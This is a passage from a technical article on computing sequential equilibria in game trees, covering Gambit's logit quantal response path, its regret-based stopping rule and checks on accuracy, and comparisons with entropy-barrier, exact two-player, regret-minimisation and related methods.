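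For a game tree, all three functions compute agent quantal response equilibria by default. Setting `use_strategic=True` switches to the normal-form model, which in the entry game leads to an equilibrium that isn't sequential, so the default is the better choice for finding a sequential equilibrium. The Gambit Project's *pygambit.nash.logit_solve* page describes the same difference for games in which players have private types. In the normal-form model, a type that occurs with probability P responds with precision λP instead of λ, so rare types make noisier choices.

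The Gambit Project's *Quantal response equilibria* tutorial uses a matching pennies game from an experiment by Jack Ochs:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.1141, 0 | 0, 1.1141 |
| Bottom | 0, 1.1141 | 0.2785, 0 |

The functions give these results:

| λ | Top | Left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.587 | 0.452 |
| 2 | 0.618 | 0.372 |
| 3 | 0.617 | 0.314 |
| Last point | 0.5000000234 | 0.1999856384 |

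A fourth function, `logit_estimate`, finds the λ that best fits observed play. In one block of Ochs's data, subjects chose Top 52.7 percent of the time and Left 36.6 percent. The estimate is λ = 1.85, at which the model predicts 61.6 percent for Top and 38.3 percent for Left.

### When the program stops

The path has no last point, so the program needs a stopping rule. The 2010 version of Gambit stopped by default when λ reached 1,000,000, as did version 16.1.1. But the effect of a given λ depends on the payoff units, so this limit was stricter in some games than in others. Even with ordinary payoffs, one probability in the last line of Gambit's sample run is 0.500011 and still moving towards 1/2.

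Version 16.2.0, released in April 2024, replaced this limit with a test of regret, the most a player could gain by changing action. The program now stops when the largest regret is at most 10⁻⁸ times the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. Scaling by the payoff range makes the rule independent of the payoff units. The parameter `maxregret` changes the factor of 10⁻⁸. Old scripts can go wrong because the command-line option `-m 100` used to stop the program at λ = 100. In current versions of Gambit, it sets the regret tolerance to 100 times the payoff range, which even random play satisfies.

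Regret can mean two things in a game tree. A player's regret is the gain from switching to the best plan for the whole game, calculated before play starts. The regret at an information set is calculated given that play has reached it. Sequential equilibrium requires zero regret at every information set, but a player's regret can be tiny just because play rarely reaches a bad decision. Since version 16.5.0, Gambit has had separate functions for the two, `max_regret` for players and `agent_max_regret` for information sets.

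The documentation describes the stopping rule in terms of the regret "of any player", but the output in the Gambit Project's *Stripped-down poker* tutorial indicates otherwise. In this game Alice gets a king or a queen with equal probability and bets or folds. If she bets, Bob calls or folds without seeing her card. In equilibrium Alice always bets with a king and bluffs with a queen a third of the time, and Bob calls two thirds of the time. Payoffs range from −2 to 2, so the default tolerance is 4 × 10⁻⁸.

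At the last point, `max_regret` is 2.66 × 10⁻⁸. The printed probabilities imply that Bob's regret, given that he has to move, is 3.99 × 10⁻⁸, just under the tolerance. `max_regret` is smaller because he moves only two thirds of the time. One step earlier, with λ about 9 percent lower, his conditional regret would have been 4.39 × 10⁻⁸, too high for the program to stop. The regret per player was already low enough four steps before the last point, so the program must have applied the test at information sets, which is the right test for a sequential equilibrium.

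This example also contradicts the claim in the Gambit Project's tutorial *Agent and standard notions of extensive form games* that a profile's maximum regret per player is never below its maximum regret per information set. The claim holds only if the regret at an information set is weighted by the probability of reaching it.

Loosening the tolerance to `maxregret=1e-4` cut the poker calculation's time by only about half, from 3.12 milliseconds to 1.57, and gave a bluffing probability of 0.33384 instead of 0.33333339. The saving is limited because each step late on the path multiplies λ by 1.1, so raising λ by a factor of 10,000 takes only about 97 more steps.

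### An upper limit on regret

At a true AQRE, regret can't exceed a limit that depends only on λ and the number of actions. Let a* be the best action at an information set with k actions. Taking logarithms in the logit formula gives, for every action a,

v(a*) − v(a) = (ln p(a*) − ln p(a))/λ.

The regret is the average of the left-hand side, with each action weighted by its probability. Averaging the right-hand side in the same way gives

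regret = (ln p(a*) − Σ p(a) ln p(a))/λ.

The first term in the brackets is never positive. The rest, −Σ p(a) ln p(a), is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how random it is. Entropy is highest when all k actions are equally likely, where it equals ln k. Therefore

regret ≤ ln(k)/λ.

For two actions at λ = 1000, this bound is 0.00069. The true maximum for two actions is lower, about 0.28/λ, because the first term cancels the entropy when the probabilities are equal.

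The bound extends to whole plans. Under a totally mixed profile in a game with perfect recall, the gain from a new plan is the sum of the gains at the information sets it passes through, each weighted by the probability of reaching that set. A player who moves at most m times in any play can therefore gain at most m ln(k)/λ by changing plans.

The bound is also a check on the software's output. If the regret at some information set exceeds ln(k)/λ by more than rounding error, the profile isn't an AQRE at that λ.

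### How accurate a mixed equilibrium is

In Ochs's game, the exact equilibrium has Top with probability 1/2 and Left with probability 0.2785/1.3926, or about 0.19999. Let p be the probability of Top and q that of Left. The column player gains 1.1141(2p − 1) by choosing Right instead of Left, so the logit condition is

ln((1 − q)/q) = 1.1141λ(2p − 1).

For large λ, q is close to its limit and the left-hand side is about 1.386. Solving for p gives

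p − 1/2 ≈ 1.386/(2 × 1.1141λ) ≈ 0.622/λ.

The printed probability of Top exceeds 1/2 by 2.34 × 10⁻⁸, so the program must have stopped at a λ of about 26.6 million.

The number of steps gives the same answer. The branch has 193 points, so it has 192 steps. If the first step has length 0.03 and each later step is 10 percent longer than the one before, the lengths add up to 26.6 million. In this game each player's two log-probabilities level off, so almost all of that distance is an increase in λ.

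The column player chooses Left, the slightly worse action, a fifth of the time. The resulting regret is 0.2 × 1.386/λ, or about 1.04 × 10⁻⁸. This is 9.4 × 10⁻⁹ of the payoff range, which just meets the default tolerance. Under the old rule, the program would have stopped near λ = 1,000,000 with an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁷. The new rule takes about 34 more steps.

### Checking an answer

A small final regret is necessary, but four checks together give much better evidence:

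1. Calculate the regret at every information set, including those that play almost never reaches, and compare it with ln(k)/λ.
2. Calculate the beliefs from log-probabilities.
3. Increase λ by a factor of ten and see which probabilities and beliefs change.
4. Use the actions that survive to guess an exact solution, and test the guess against the definition of sequential equilibrium.

The second check matters because Gambit returns ordinary probabilities, which can round to zero. In Selten's horse, the probabilities of D and d round to zero when λ passes about 750, but λ would have to reach about 13,000 to bring player 3's regret below the default tolerance. Since version 16.6.0, Gambit returns no belief at an information set that the profile reaches with probability zero.

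One way around this is to use `logit_solve_lambda` to compute a point at λ = 500, where all the probabilities are still large enough to store. The belief in D at that point is about 0.329. Another way is to recover the logarithms from the payoffs, since the log-odds of two actions are λ times the difference in their conditional payoffs.

The third check sorts actions by how their probabilities change when λ rises tenfold. An action that stays at about the same positive probability is part of the limiting mixture. One that practically disappears is inferior. One that shrinks only about tenfold, like L in the horse, must be tied with a surviving action in the limit, because a fixed payoff disadvantage would make its probability fall much faster.

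Such ties give the equations for the exact solution. In the horse, the tie between L and R fixes the belief in D at 1/3. When several players randomise, one equates the payoffs of all the surviving actions at each information set and solves for the probabilities. The path already provides the sequence that consistency requires, so one only has to test sequential rationality. Gambit can evaluate a profile entered as exact fractions, which shows whether a regret is exactly zero or only very small.

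If the equations are too hard to solve exactly, the answers at two values of λ can be combined to estimate the limit. In the earlier matching pennies game, Top had a probability of 0.5110 at λ = 100 and 0.50110 at λ = 1000. If the error is proportional to 1/λ, the limit is (10 × 0.50110 − 0.5110)/9, or 0.5000. This estimate is less accurate for the belief in the horse game, because the error there also contains ln λ.

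### Small regret in the wrong place

A profile can have very small regret everywhere and still be far from any sequential equilibrium. For example, in one entry game the entrant gets 2 if it stays out, 3 if it enters and the incumbent accepts, and 0 if it enters and the incumbent fights. After entry, the incumbent gets only 0.0001 more by accepting than by fighting.

At λ = 1000, the incumbent accepts with probability 0.525. Entry is then worth 1.57 to the entrant, who almost certainly stays out. The largest regret is less than 0.00005. But in the only sequential equilibrium, the incumbent always accepts, so the entrant enters.

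Comparing this profile with the one at λ = 100 wouldn't reveal the problem, because the entrant stays out in both. The entrant prefers to enter only when λ exceeds about 6,900. The default tolerance is strict enough for this game if payoffs range from 0 to 3, because the program would continue to a λ of about 81,000. But if accepting were better by only 10⁻⁸, the incumbent's regret would always be within the tolerance. The program could then stop at a λ of about 33 and report that the entrant stays out.

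Guessing an exact solution helps here. In the limit, the incumbent can't mix between two actions whose payoffs differ at all, so the profile near 1/2 can't be exact.

### Cao and Dang's accuracy test

Cao and Dang base their criticism of the accuracy of Turocy's method on the two games with known solutions mentioned earlier. In each game, two players randomise after a first move that player 1 avoids in equilibrium. Cao and Dang's new method, which also reduces noise gradually, came closer to the exact probabilities than either Gambit 16.2.1 or their own program for Turocy's equations. But they ran the new method to a λ of about 100,000 and don't say at what λ the other two stopped.

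Their published probabilities make it possible to infer the missing values. In the first game, x is the probability that player 1 chooses L and y the probability that player 2 chooses U. The exact values are 2/7 and 1/8. If the payoffs are integers, the simplest payoff differences with these solutions are 1 − 8y for player 1 and 7x − 2 for player 2. The logit conditions are then

1 − 8y = ln(x/(1 − x))/λ and 7x − 2 = ln(y/(1 − y))/λ.

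Gambit's x = 0.284830 and y = 0.125367 give λ = 314 in both equations. The figures from Cao and Dang's program for Turocy's equations give λ = 300 in both. In the second game, where both exact probabilities are 2/3, the same calculation gives λ = 559 for Gambit and again λ = 300 for Cao and Dang's program. The last row below shows what the logit equations would give at Cao and Dang's noise level.

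| | λ | First game: L | First game: U | Second game: A | Second game: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | | 0.285714 | 0.125000 | 0.666667 | 0.666667 |
| Turocy's equations, Cao and Dang's program | 300 | 0.284789 | 0.125384 | 0.665893 | 0.667433 |
| Gambit 16.2.1 | 314 and 559 | 0.284830 | 0.125367 | 0.666252 | 0.667079 |
| Cao and Dang's method | about 100,000 | 0.285710 | 0.125000 | 0.666654 | 0.666660 |
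| Logit equations, calculated here | 100,000 | 0.285712 | 0.125001 | 0.666664 | 0.666669 |

At the same noise level, Turocy's equations are about as accurate as the new method in the first game and more accurate in the second. So essentially all of the gap comes from stopping at different noise levels. This inference depends on the assumed payoff differences. If the true differences were twice as large, the inferred values of λ would be half as large. But four separate equations give the same round number, 300, which would be an odd coincidence if the assumption were wrong.

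The comparison still shows a practical problem with Gambit 16.2.1. At λ = 314, both players who randomise have a regret of about 0.0008, far above a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ times any ordinary payoff range. The run must therefore have ended for some reason other than meeting the tolerance at these information sets.

Underflow is a plausible explanation. The smallest probability that double precision can store is about exp(−745). The probability of player 1's first move would reach that limit at λ = 314 if the move lowered player 1's payoff by 19/8, and at λ = 559 if it lowered the payoff by 4/3. Both losses are consistent with integer payoffs, which make the loss a multiple of 1/8 in the first game and 1/3 in the second. *Gambit Documentation* (Gambit Project, 2026) states that the program assumes uniform beliefs at information sets that have probability zero because of chance moves. If it did the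 same after underflow, the belief in the first game would jump from about 1/8 to 1/2, and the corrector could no longer follow the curve. Only a rerun of the old version could confirm this.

### Signs of a failed run

A stalled run takes ever shorter steps and ends with λ hardly changing, while the regret is still above the tolerance. This can happen at a bifurcation. In the discussion of AndresFerCervell's proposed fix, Turocy asked for the tracing routine to return whether it had succeeded, because a user's script can't detect warnings that the program only prints. The next beta, not yet released, reports any bifurcations it finds and how it handled them. Its result also includes whether the run converged. In the current release, users can check for a stall by looking at the regret and the last few points from `logit_solve_branch`.

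Gambit versions also differ in how they leave a bifurcation. Version 16.2.0 introduced small perturbations to do this, and the next beta changes them. Two versions may therefore find different equilibria of the same symmetric game, so a published result should include the version number.

A missed turning point shows up as a sudden change in the probabilities between two neighbouring points, like the jump from 0.60 to 0.94 in the project game. The user can fix this by repeating the run with a smaller `first_step` and a `max_accel` closer to 1, then comparing the results. In Ochs's game, lowering `max_accel` from 1.1 to 1.02 would raise the number of steps from 192 to about 840, which is still manageable. A list of λ values isn't enough for this check, because the branch can pass through the same λ several times.

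Underflow produces probabilities of exactly zero, missing beliefs, or beliefs that are suspiciously even. Zeros are a problem only when they occur on every route to some information set. In the poker game, the program prints 0.0 for the probability that Alice folds a king, which is harmless because Bob's information set is still reached often.

Badly scaled payoffs can make the program stop too early, even though the tolerance is relative. Suppose Ochs's game had an extra outcome that no one would ever choose, with a payoff of −1,000,000 for one player. The payoff range would be about 1,000,000, so the default tolerance would allow a regret of 0.01. The program could then stop at a λ of about 28, where the probability of Top is still about 0.52. Checking the regret in the original payoff units reveals the problem, and a smaller `maxregret` fixes it.

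## Other ways to compute a sequential equilibrium

Gambit's logit path works for any finite game with perfect recall, but it always starts from random play, returns only one equilibrium and slows down as the tree grows. Other methods can start anywhere, give exact answers or handle much larger games, but most work only for two players or compute something close to a sequential equilibrium instead.

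### Starting from any profile

Cao and Dang's entropy-barrier method is the closest relative of the logit path, and it also allows any number of players. A number t falls from 1 to 0, and at each information set the player chooses probabilities p(a) to maximise

(1 − t)π Σ p(a)v(a) − tπ Σ p(a)(ln p(a) − ln p₀(a)).

Here π is the probability of reaching the information set, v(a) is the conditional payoff, and p₀ is a totally mixed starting profile that the user chooses. The first sum is the expected payoff, and the second penalizes moving away from p₀.

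At the maximum, the player can't gain by shifting a little probability from one action to another, so (1 − t)v(a) − t(ln p(a) − ln p₀(a)) has the same value for every action. Dividing by t and taking exponentials gives

p(a) = p₀(a)exp(λv(a)) / Σ p₀(b)exp(λv(b)), with λ = (1 − t)/t.

This is the logit formula with each action weighted by its starting probability. At t = 1 the precision λ is zero and everyone plays p₀. The probability π cancels because it multiplies both the payoff and the penalty. If π multiplied only the payoff, the exponent would be λπv(a). Players would then have almost no incentive to choose well at information sets that play rarely reaches, as in the normal-form model.

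The other difference from an AQRE is the vanishing trembles, which also mattered in the horse. Players calculate v(a) as if each action b at every other information set had probability (1 − τ)p(b) + η(b), where η(b) is the tremble on b and τ is the sum of the trembles at that information set.

Varying the starting profile makes it possible to look for several equilibria of the same game. In the earlier coordination game, where player 1 prefers matching on A and player 2 on B, the logit path from random play ends with both choosing A. If both instead start by choosing A with probability 0.2, B is the better action for each of them, and the path ends with both choosing B as long as the trembles are small. The starting profile also affects how players mix between equally good actions. A player who starts with a 90 to 10 split between two such actions keeps it at every λ, whereas ordinary logit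 always gives an even split. The method can therefore reach sequential equilibria that are not limits of AQREs.

The method replaces each probability p with the variable w = 1/(1 − ln p), which lies between 0 and 1, so the path stays in a bounded region. For example, a log-probability of −2 million becomes a w of about 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The trembles also reduce rounding problems. If they are proportional to t, an information set that play reaches only after three trembles has a probability of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ at t = 10⁻⁵. A computer can easily store that number, unlike exp(−300,000), which is about the logit probability of three mistakes that each lower the payoff by 1.

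But trembles of this size don't make the limit trembling-hand perfect. Suppose, as before, that T is better than B only if the other player makes a mistake, and then by 1. If the tremble puts probability t on that mistake, T's advantage is about t. Since λt is close to 1, T goes from being as likely as B to about 2.7 times as likely, which gives it a probability of 0.73. T's probability is 0.5 in the AQRE limit and must be 1 in a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium.

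Cao and Dang show that a connected set of solutions links t = 1 to t = 0, and that every limit point at t = 0 is a sequential equilibrium. The connected set may contain crossings, so they subtract a small vector, multiplied by t(1 − t), from the equations to get a single smooth path. Almost any sufficiently small vector removes the crossings. In a symmetric game, the choice of vector can determine which equilibrium the path reaches.

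One step in this argument needs care, because the equations at each information set include the factor π but the added vector doesn't. If play reaches an information set only after two trembles proportional to t, π shrinks like t², so the added vector eventually outweighs the payoffs there. Cao and Dang refer to an earlier paper for the detailed proofs. A tiny vector may do no harm at the values of t where a program stops, but it is worth checking the regret, without the factor π, at every information set of the final profile.

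### How long the entropy-barrier method takes

Cao and Dang tested two formulations that describe the same equilibria with different variables. For each size of game, they generated ten random games with integer payoffs between −10 and 10. They ran MATLAB code on a machine with two 2.5 GHz Xeon processors.

| Players | Information sets per player | Actions per information set | First formulation, average | Second formulation, average |
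|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11, 21 | 2 | 227 s | 65 s |
| 2 | 43, 85 | 2 | 2,093 s | 681 s |
| 3 | 5, 9, 18 | 2 | 831 s | 227 s |
| 3 | 1, 1, 2 | 2, 25, 25 | 462 s | 189 s |
| 7 | 16 in total | 2, 3 or 5 | 3,785 s | 2,226 s |

The second formulation is faster because it takes fewer steps. In the two-player games with 43 and 85 information sets, it needed an average of 173 steps, compared with 585 for the first, although each of its steps took slightly longer (3.9 seconds instead of 3.6).

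The number of information sets doesn't predict the running time well. The seven-player games have only 16 information sets but took more than three times as long as the two-player games, which have 128. Individual times for the second formulation ranged from 581 to 8,207 seconds. The average of ten whole numbers has at most one decimal place, so the average of 342.67 steps reported for the second formulation can't come from ten games, and at least one run seems to be missing.

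These timings only compare the two formulations with each other, so they don't show whether either is faster than Gambit. The earlier accuracy comparison also doesn't favour the new method once all the programs stop at the same λ. The best reason to use the new method is that the user can freely choose the starting point.

### Exact answers for two players

Miltersen and Sørensen's *Computing sequential equilibria for two-player games* avoids both noise and rounding. It builds on the sequence form, a compact description of a game tree that replaces action probabilities with realisation weights. The weight of a point in the tree is the product of the player's own action probabilities on the path to it. With perfect recall, all points in one of the player's information sets have the same weight.

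The weights of the actions at an information set add up to the weight of the set, so the weights satisfy linear equations. If x and y list the two players' weights, the expected payoff is xᵀAy for some matrix A. This payoff is linear in each player's weights when the other's are fixed. In a zero-sum game, one can therefore find optimal strategies by linear programming, which means maximising a linear function subject to linear constraints. The number of weights, unlike the number of complete plans, grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

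Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel developed this method for Nash equilibria, and other researchers have used it on simplified versions of Texas hold'em with roughly ten million positions each. But the strategies it finds can include foolish moves after an opponent's mistake. In an example from Miltersen and Sørensen, player 1 can end the game or offer player 2 $1,000 for correctly guessing whether the top card of a shuffled deck is the ace of spades. Gambit's version of the linear program found an equilibrium in which player 1 makes no offer and player 2 would guess that the card is the ace of spades, which is wrong 51 times out of 52. Since player 1 never makes the offer, the bad guess doesn't lower player 2's expected payoff.

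Their remedy is to require small mistakes. A point that a player reaches after k of their own actions must have a weight of at least εᵏ. In the card game, player 1 must then make the offer with probability at least ε, and player 2 must give each guess at least that much. The solution is

- offer: ε
- guess "ace of spades": ε
- guess "another card": 1 − ε

As ε goes to zero, player 2 guesses correctly with the highest possible probability. Player 2's belief that the top card is the ace is (ε/52)/ε, which equals 1/52 for every ε.

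The program runs the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, with polynomials in ε as entries, so it never has to choose a value for ε. To decide whether a polynomial is positive for all sufficiently small ε, it checks the sign of its lowest-order term. For example, 2ε² − 1000ε³ counts as positive because ε³ becomes negligible beside ε² as ε shrinks. Each resulting action probability is a ratio of two polynomials, and their lowest-order terms give the exact limit, so there is no need to raise λ or set a stopping rule.

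Miltersen and Sørensen prove that this method can find a sequential equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game in polynomial time. The version with that guarantee is impractical because it sets ε to a fraction so small that writing it takes a huge number of digits. The version that treats ε as a symbol is practical but can take exponentially many steps in the worst case. Both find a quasi-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than a sequential one.

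In two-player games where payoffs don't add up to zero, the equilibrium conditions form a linear complementarity problem instead of a linear program. This is a set of linear conditions in which paired quantities can't both be positive. Here the paired quantities are the amount by which an action's weight exceeds its minimum and the payoff lost by choosing that action. Miltersen and Sørensen solve the problem using Lemke's algorithm with ε left symbolic, but without a polynomial-time guarantee. The approach doesn't extend to three players because the expected payoff then contains products of three plans, which makes each player's conditions nonlinear.

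On a poker game with 91 positions, their Java program took 6 seconds with exact fractions, while Gambit's logit method took 75 seconds. But the comparison used a version of Gambit from 2004, six years before Turocy published the logarithmic equations, so it is weak evidence about current speeds.

The two approaches can select different equilibria when there are ties. Suppose a single player chooses between a safe action that pays 0 and a risky action that leads to a second choice between 0 and −1,000. The only trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is to play safe, because the player might make a mistake at the second choice. Miltersen and Sørensen's method can return the risky action with certainty, since quasi-perfect players ignore their own future mistakes. In the AQRE, the log-odds of safe over risky are 1000λ/(1 + exp(1000λ)), which go to zero as λ grows, so the limit is an even split.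 All three are sequential equilibria.

### Regret minimisation with beliefs

For larger two-player games, many programs use counterfactual regret minimisation, or CFR. The program plays the game against itself many times. At each information set, it adds up how much better each action would have done than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to these totals, called regrets, ignoring negative ones. In two-player zero-sum games, the average strategy converges to a Nash equilibrium. CFR weights each regret by the probability that the opponent and chance allow play to reach the information set, so if the opponent stops playing towards an information set, the program stops learning there.

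Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman (2026), in *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis*, remove this weight. Their algorithm, PBE-CFR, calculates regrets from the player's current belief, as if play had already reached the information set. After each round it updates the beliefs, using Bayes' rule at information sets that the current strategies reach. For the other information sets, it ranks the points of the tree by plausibility and spreads the belief evenly over the most plausible points in each set.

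The result is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in Bonanno's sense, which need not be a sequential equilibrium. Even if it is one, its beliefs can differ from those of the AQRE limit. In the earlier game, where mistake M loses little payoff and mistake R loses a lot, the AQRE limit assigns probability 1 to M, and player 2 chooses Left. If the ranking treats M and R as equally plausible, each has probability 1/2, and player 2 chooses Right.

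Konicki and colleagues prove convergence for two-player zero-sum games, with a bound on regret that shrinks like 1/√T after T rounds. For other two-player games they have only experimental evidence. They ran the algorithm on about 2,000 games derived from two variants of the card game Goofspiel, with payoffs of around 10. The table shows the largest regret at any information set, averaged over the games:

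| Rounds | Smaller variant | Larger variant |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0104 | 0.0113 |
| 1,000 | 0.0080 | 0.0099 |
| 2,000 | 0.0078 | 0.0097 |
| 5,000 | 0.0073 | 0.0096 |

These regrets are small, but ten times as many rounds reduced them by only 30 and 15 percent, whereas a 1/√T rate would have reduced them by 68 percent. In at least some of the games, the algorithm may be settling near an equilibrium without converging to one. One could use the result as a guess for an exact solution, as with Gambit's output.

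PBE-CFR usually took longer than ordinary CFR, but less than ten times as long. One processor core and 3 gigabytes of memory were enough for every run.

### Learning with built-in noise

A program can also learn a noisy equilibrium directly. Samuel Sokota and co-authors introduced magnetic mirror descent in 2022 for two-player zero-sum games. It repeatedly updates each player's probabilities by the rule

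new p(a) ∝ [p(a) m(a)^(ηα) exp(ηv(a))]^(1/(1+ηα)).

The symbol ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to one. The "magnet" m is a fixed strategy that attracts p, α is the strength of the attraction, and η is the step size. When the probabilities stop changing, the rule reduces to p(a) ∝ m(a)exp(v(a)/α). This is Cao and Dang's weighted logit formula without the trembles, with m as the starting profile and λ = 1/α.

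The kind of equilibrium the rule reaches depends on which payoffs go into v(a). Sokota and co-authors proved fast convergence to the normal-form QRE, where each extra correct digit takes about the same number of updates. But as the entry game showed, normal-form QREs can converge to an equilibrium that isn't sequential. With conditional payoffs at each information set, the rule instead stops at an AQRE. Sokota and co-authors observed this convergence in small games but didn't prove it. Their proof for the normal form relies on monotonicity, which conditional payoffs can lack because they involve division by the probability of reaching the information set.

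Small steps avoid the cycling that can keep repeated substitution from converging. In the lopsided matching pennies game at λ = 10, magnetic mirror descent shrinks small deviations from the equilibrium if η is below about 0.46. But it slows down as λ grows. Even with the best step size, each further correct digit takes about 210 updates at λ = 10 and about 21,000 at λ = 100. Late on the path, Gambit takes only about 24 steps to multiply λ by ten.

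An update needs only payoffs, though, not their derivatives, and a neural network can estimate payoffs from simulated play in games whose trees are far too large to store. DeepNash, DeepMind's program for the board game Stratego, uses a related method. It learns a strategy close to a reference strategy, makes that strategy the new reference, and repeats. This removes the need to raise λ, but the convergence proofs for such methods concern Nash equilibria of two-player zero-sum games. Stratego is too large for anyone to check the regret at every information set, so the main evidence that the method works is that DeepNash plays well.

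### Logit paths for normal-form refinements

Hou and colleagues combine a free starting profile with trembles, as the entropy-barrier method does, but apply them to complete plans. They set precision to λ = exp(1/t − 1) − 1 and make the trembles proportional to t, so as t goes to zero, precision grows far faster than the trembles shrink. If a plan is worse than another only because of a tremble, λ times its disadvantage still goes to infinity, and its probability goes to zero. The limit is therefore normal-form perfect.

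Their reformulation in terms of sequences cut the median time from 340 seconds to about 8 in three-player games with five moves and two actions per move, although the original system had slightly fewer variables. The original method failed on all the larger games. In four-player games up to 50 moves deep, the faster of their two new versions took a median of 591 seconds and failed in 25 percent of cases. These trees must have few branches, since 50 free choices between two actions would give over 10¹⁵ endings.

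The same program can compute ordinary normal-form QREs for any number of players if the user removes the trembles and starts from uniform play. Neither use guarantees a sequential equilibrium.

*Characterization and Computation of Normal-Form Proper Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Hou, Cao and Dang, 2026) presents two path-following methods for computing proper equilibrium, a concept due to Roger Myerson. It requires a worse plan to be at most ε times as likely as any better plan, so worse mistakes are much rarer. The outcome of a normal-form proper equilibrium is always sequentially rational. But the equilibrium doesn't include beliefs, so anyone who needs a full assessment has to construct them separately.

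### Games that can go on forever

In a stochastic game, players move between states, choosing actions and receiving payoffs in each one, possibly without end. Economists use such games to model firms that compete over many years. A stationary equilibrium gives each player a strategy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every state, including states that play never reaches.

The logit formula also applies to stochastic games if v(a) includes the discounted value of the states that may follow. As λ rises, players approach a stationary equilibrium. Eibelshäuser and co-authors (2023) developed a related method, the logarithmic stochastic tracing procedure. Players first respond to a fixed guess about what the others will do, and the others' actual strategies gradually replace the guess. A logarithmic penalty keeps every action's probability positive along the way. The method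 is guaranteed to converge in all finite discounted stochastic games, not only generic ones.

These methods don't require beliefs because every player sees the current state. They are the natural choice for long games without hidden information, but they can't solve a game like Selten's horse, where the difficulty is working out what player 3 believes.

### Finding every equilibrium

A path-following program finds at most one equilibrium per run, and running it from many starting profiles can't show that it has found them all. Cao and Dang, for example, solve a second game of Selten's by hand and find two infinite families of sequential equilibria and an isolated one, in which player 1 chooses A with probability 24/49.

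The 2024 paper *Symbolic Computation of Sequential Equilibria* writes consistency and sequential rationality as a finite system of polynomial equations and inequalities whose solutions are exactly the sequential equilibria. For small games, a computer algebra program can then describe the whole set, but the general algorithms for such systems become extremely slow as the number of variables grows.

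### Choosing a method

With three or more players, the options are Gambit and the entropy-barrier method. Gambit is easier to start with because it is established software, and the entropy-barrier method is useful for exploring other equilibria. With two players, the symbolic perturbation method gives an exact answer if an implementation is available and the game tree fits in memory. Regret minimisation and magnetic mirror descent suit larger two-player games, but their guarantees are weaker.

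| Method | Games | What it finds | What is proved | Reported performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turocy's logit path | Any number of players | One sequential equilibrium | Convergence in generic games | Auction with 2 bidders, 50 types each and 100 bids: 20 minutes |
| Cao and Dang's entropy barrier | Any number of players | One sequential equilibrium, from any start | Limit points are sequential equilibria | 128 information sets: 11 minutes on average |
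| Miltersen and Sørensen, zero-sum | Two players | One quasi-perfect equilibrium, exactly | Polynomial time, in an impractical version | 91 positions: 6 seconds |
| Miltersen and Sørensen, general-sum | Two players | One quasi-perfect equilibrium, exactly | Correctness, but not polynomial time | None in the original paper |
| Konicki and colleagues' PBE-CFR | Two players | Perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Convergence in zero-sum games only | About 2,000 card games, average regret near 0.01 |
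| Magnetic mirror descent | Two players, zero-sum | Normal-form QRE or AQRE | Convergence to normal-form QRE only | AQREs of small games |
| Hou and colleagues' sequence-form logit | Any number of players | Normal-form perfect equilibrium | A smooth path for almost all small perturbations | Trees 50 moves deep: 10 minutes, with 25% failures |
| Logarithmic stochastic tracing | Stochastic games | Stationary equilibrium | Convergence in all finite discounted games | Not comparable, as there are no hidden moves |
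| Symbolic computation | Small games | All sequential equilibria | Completeness | Small games only |
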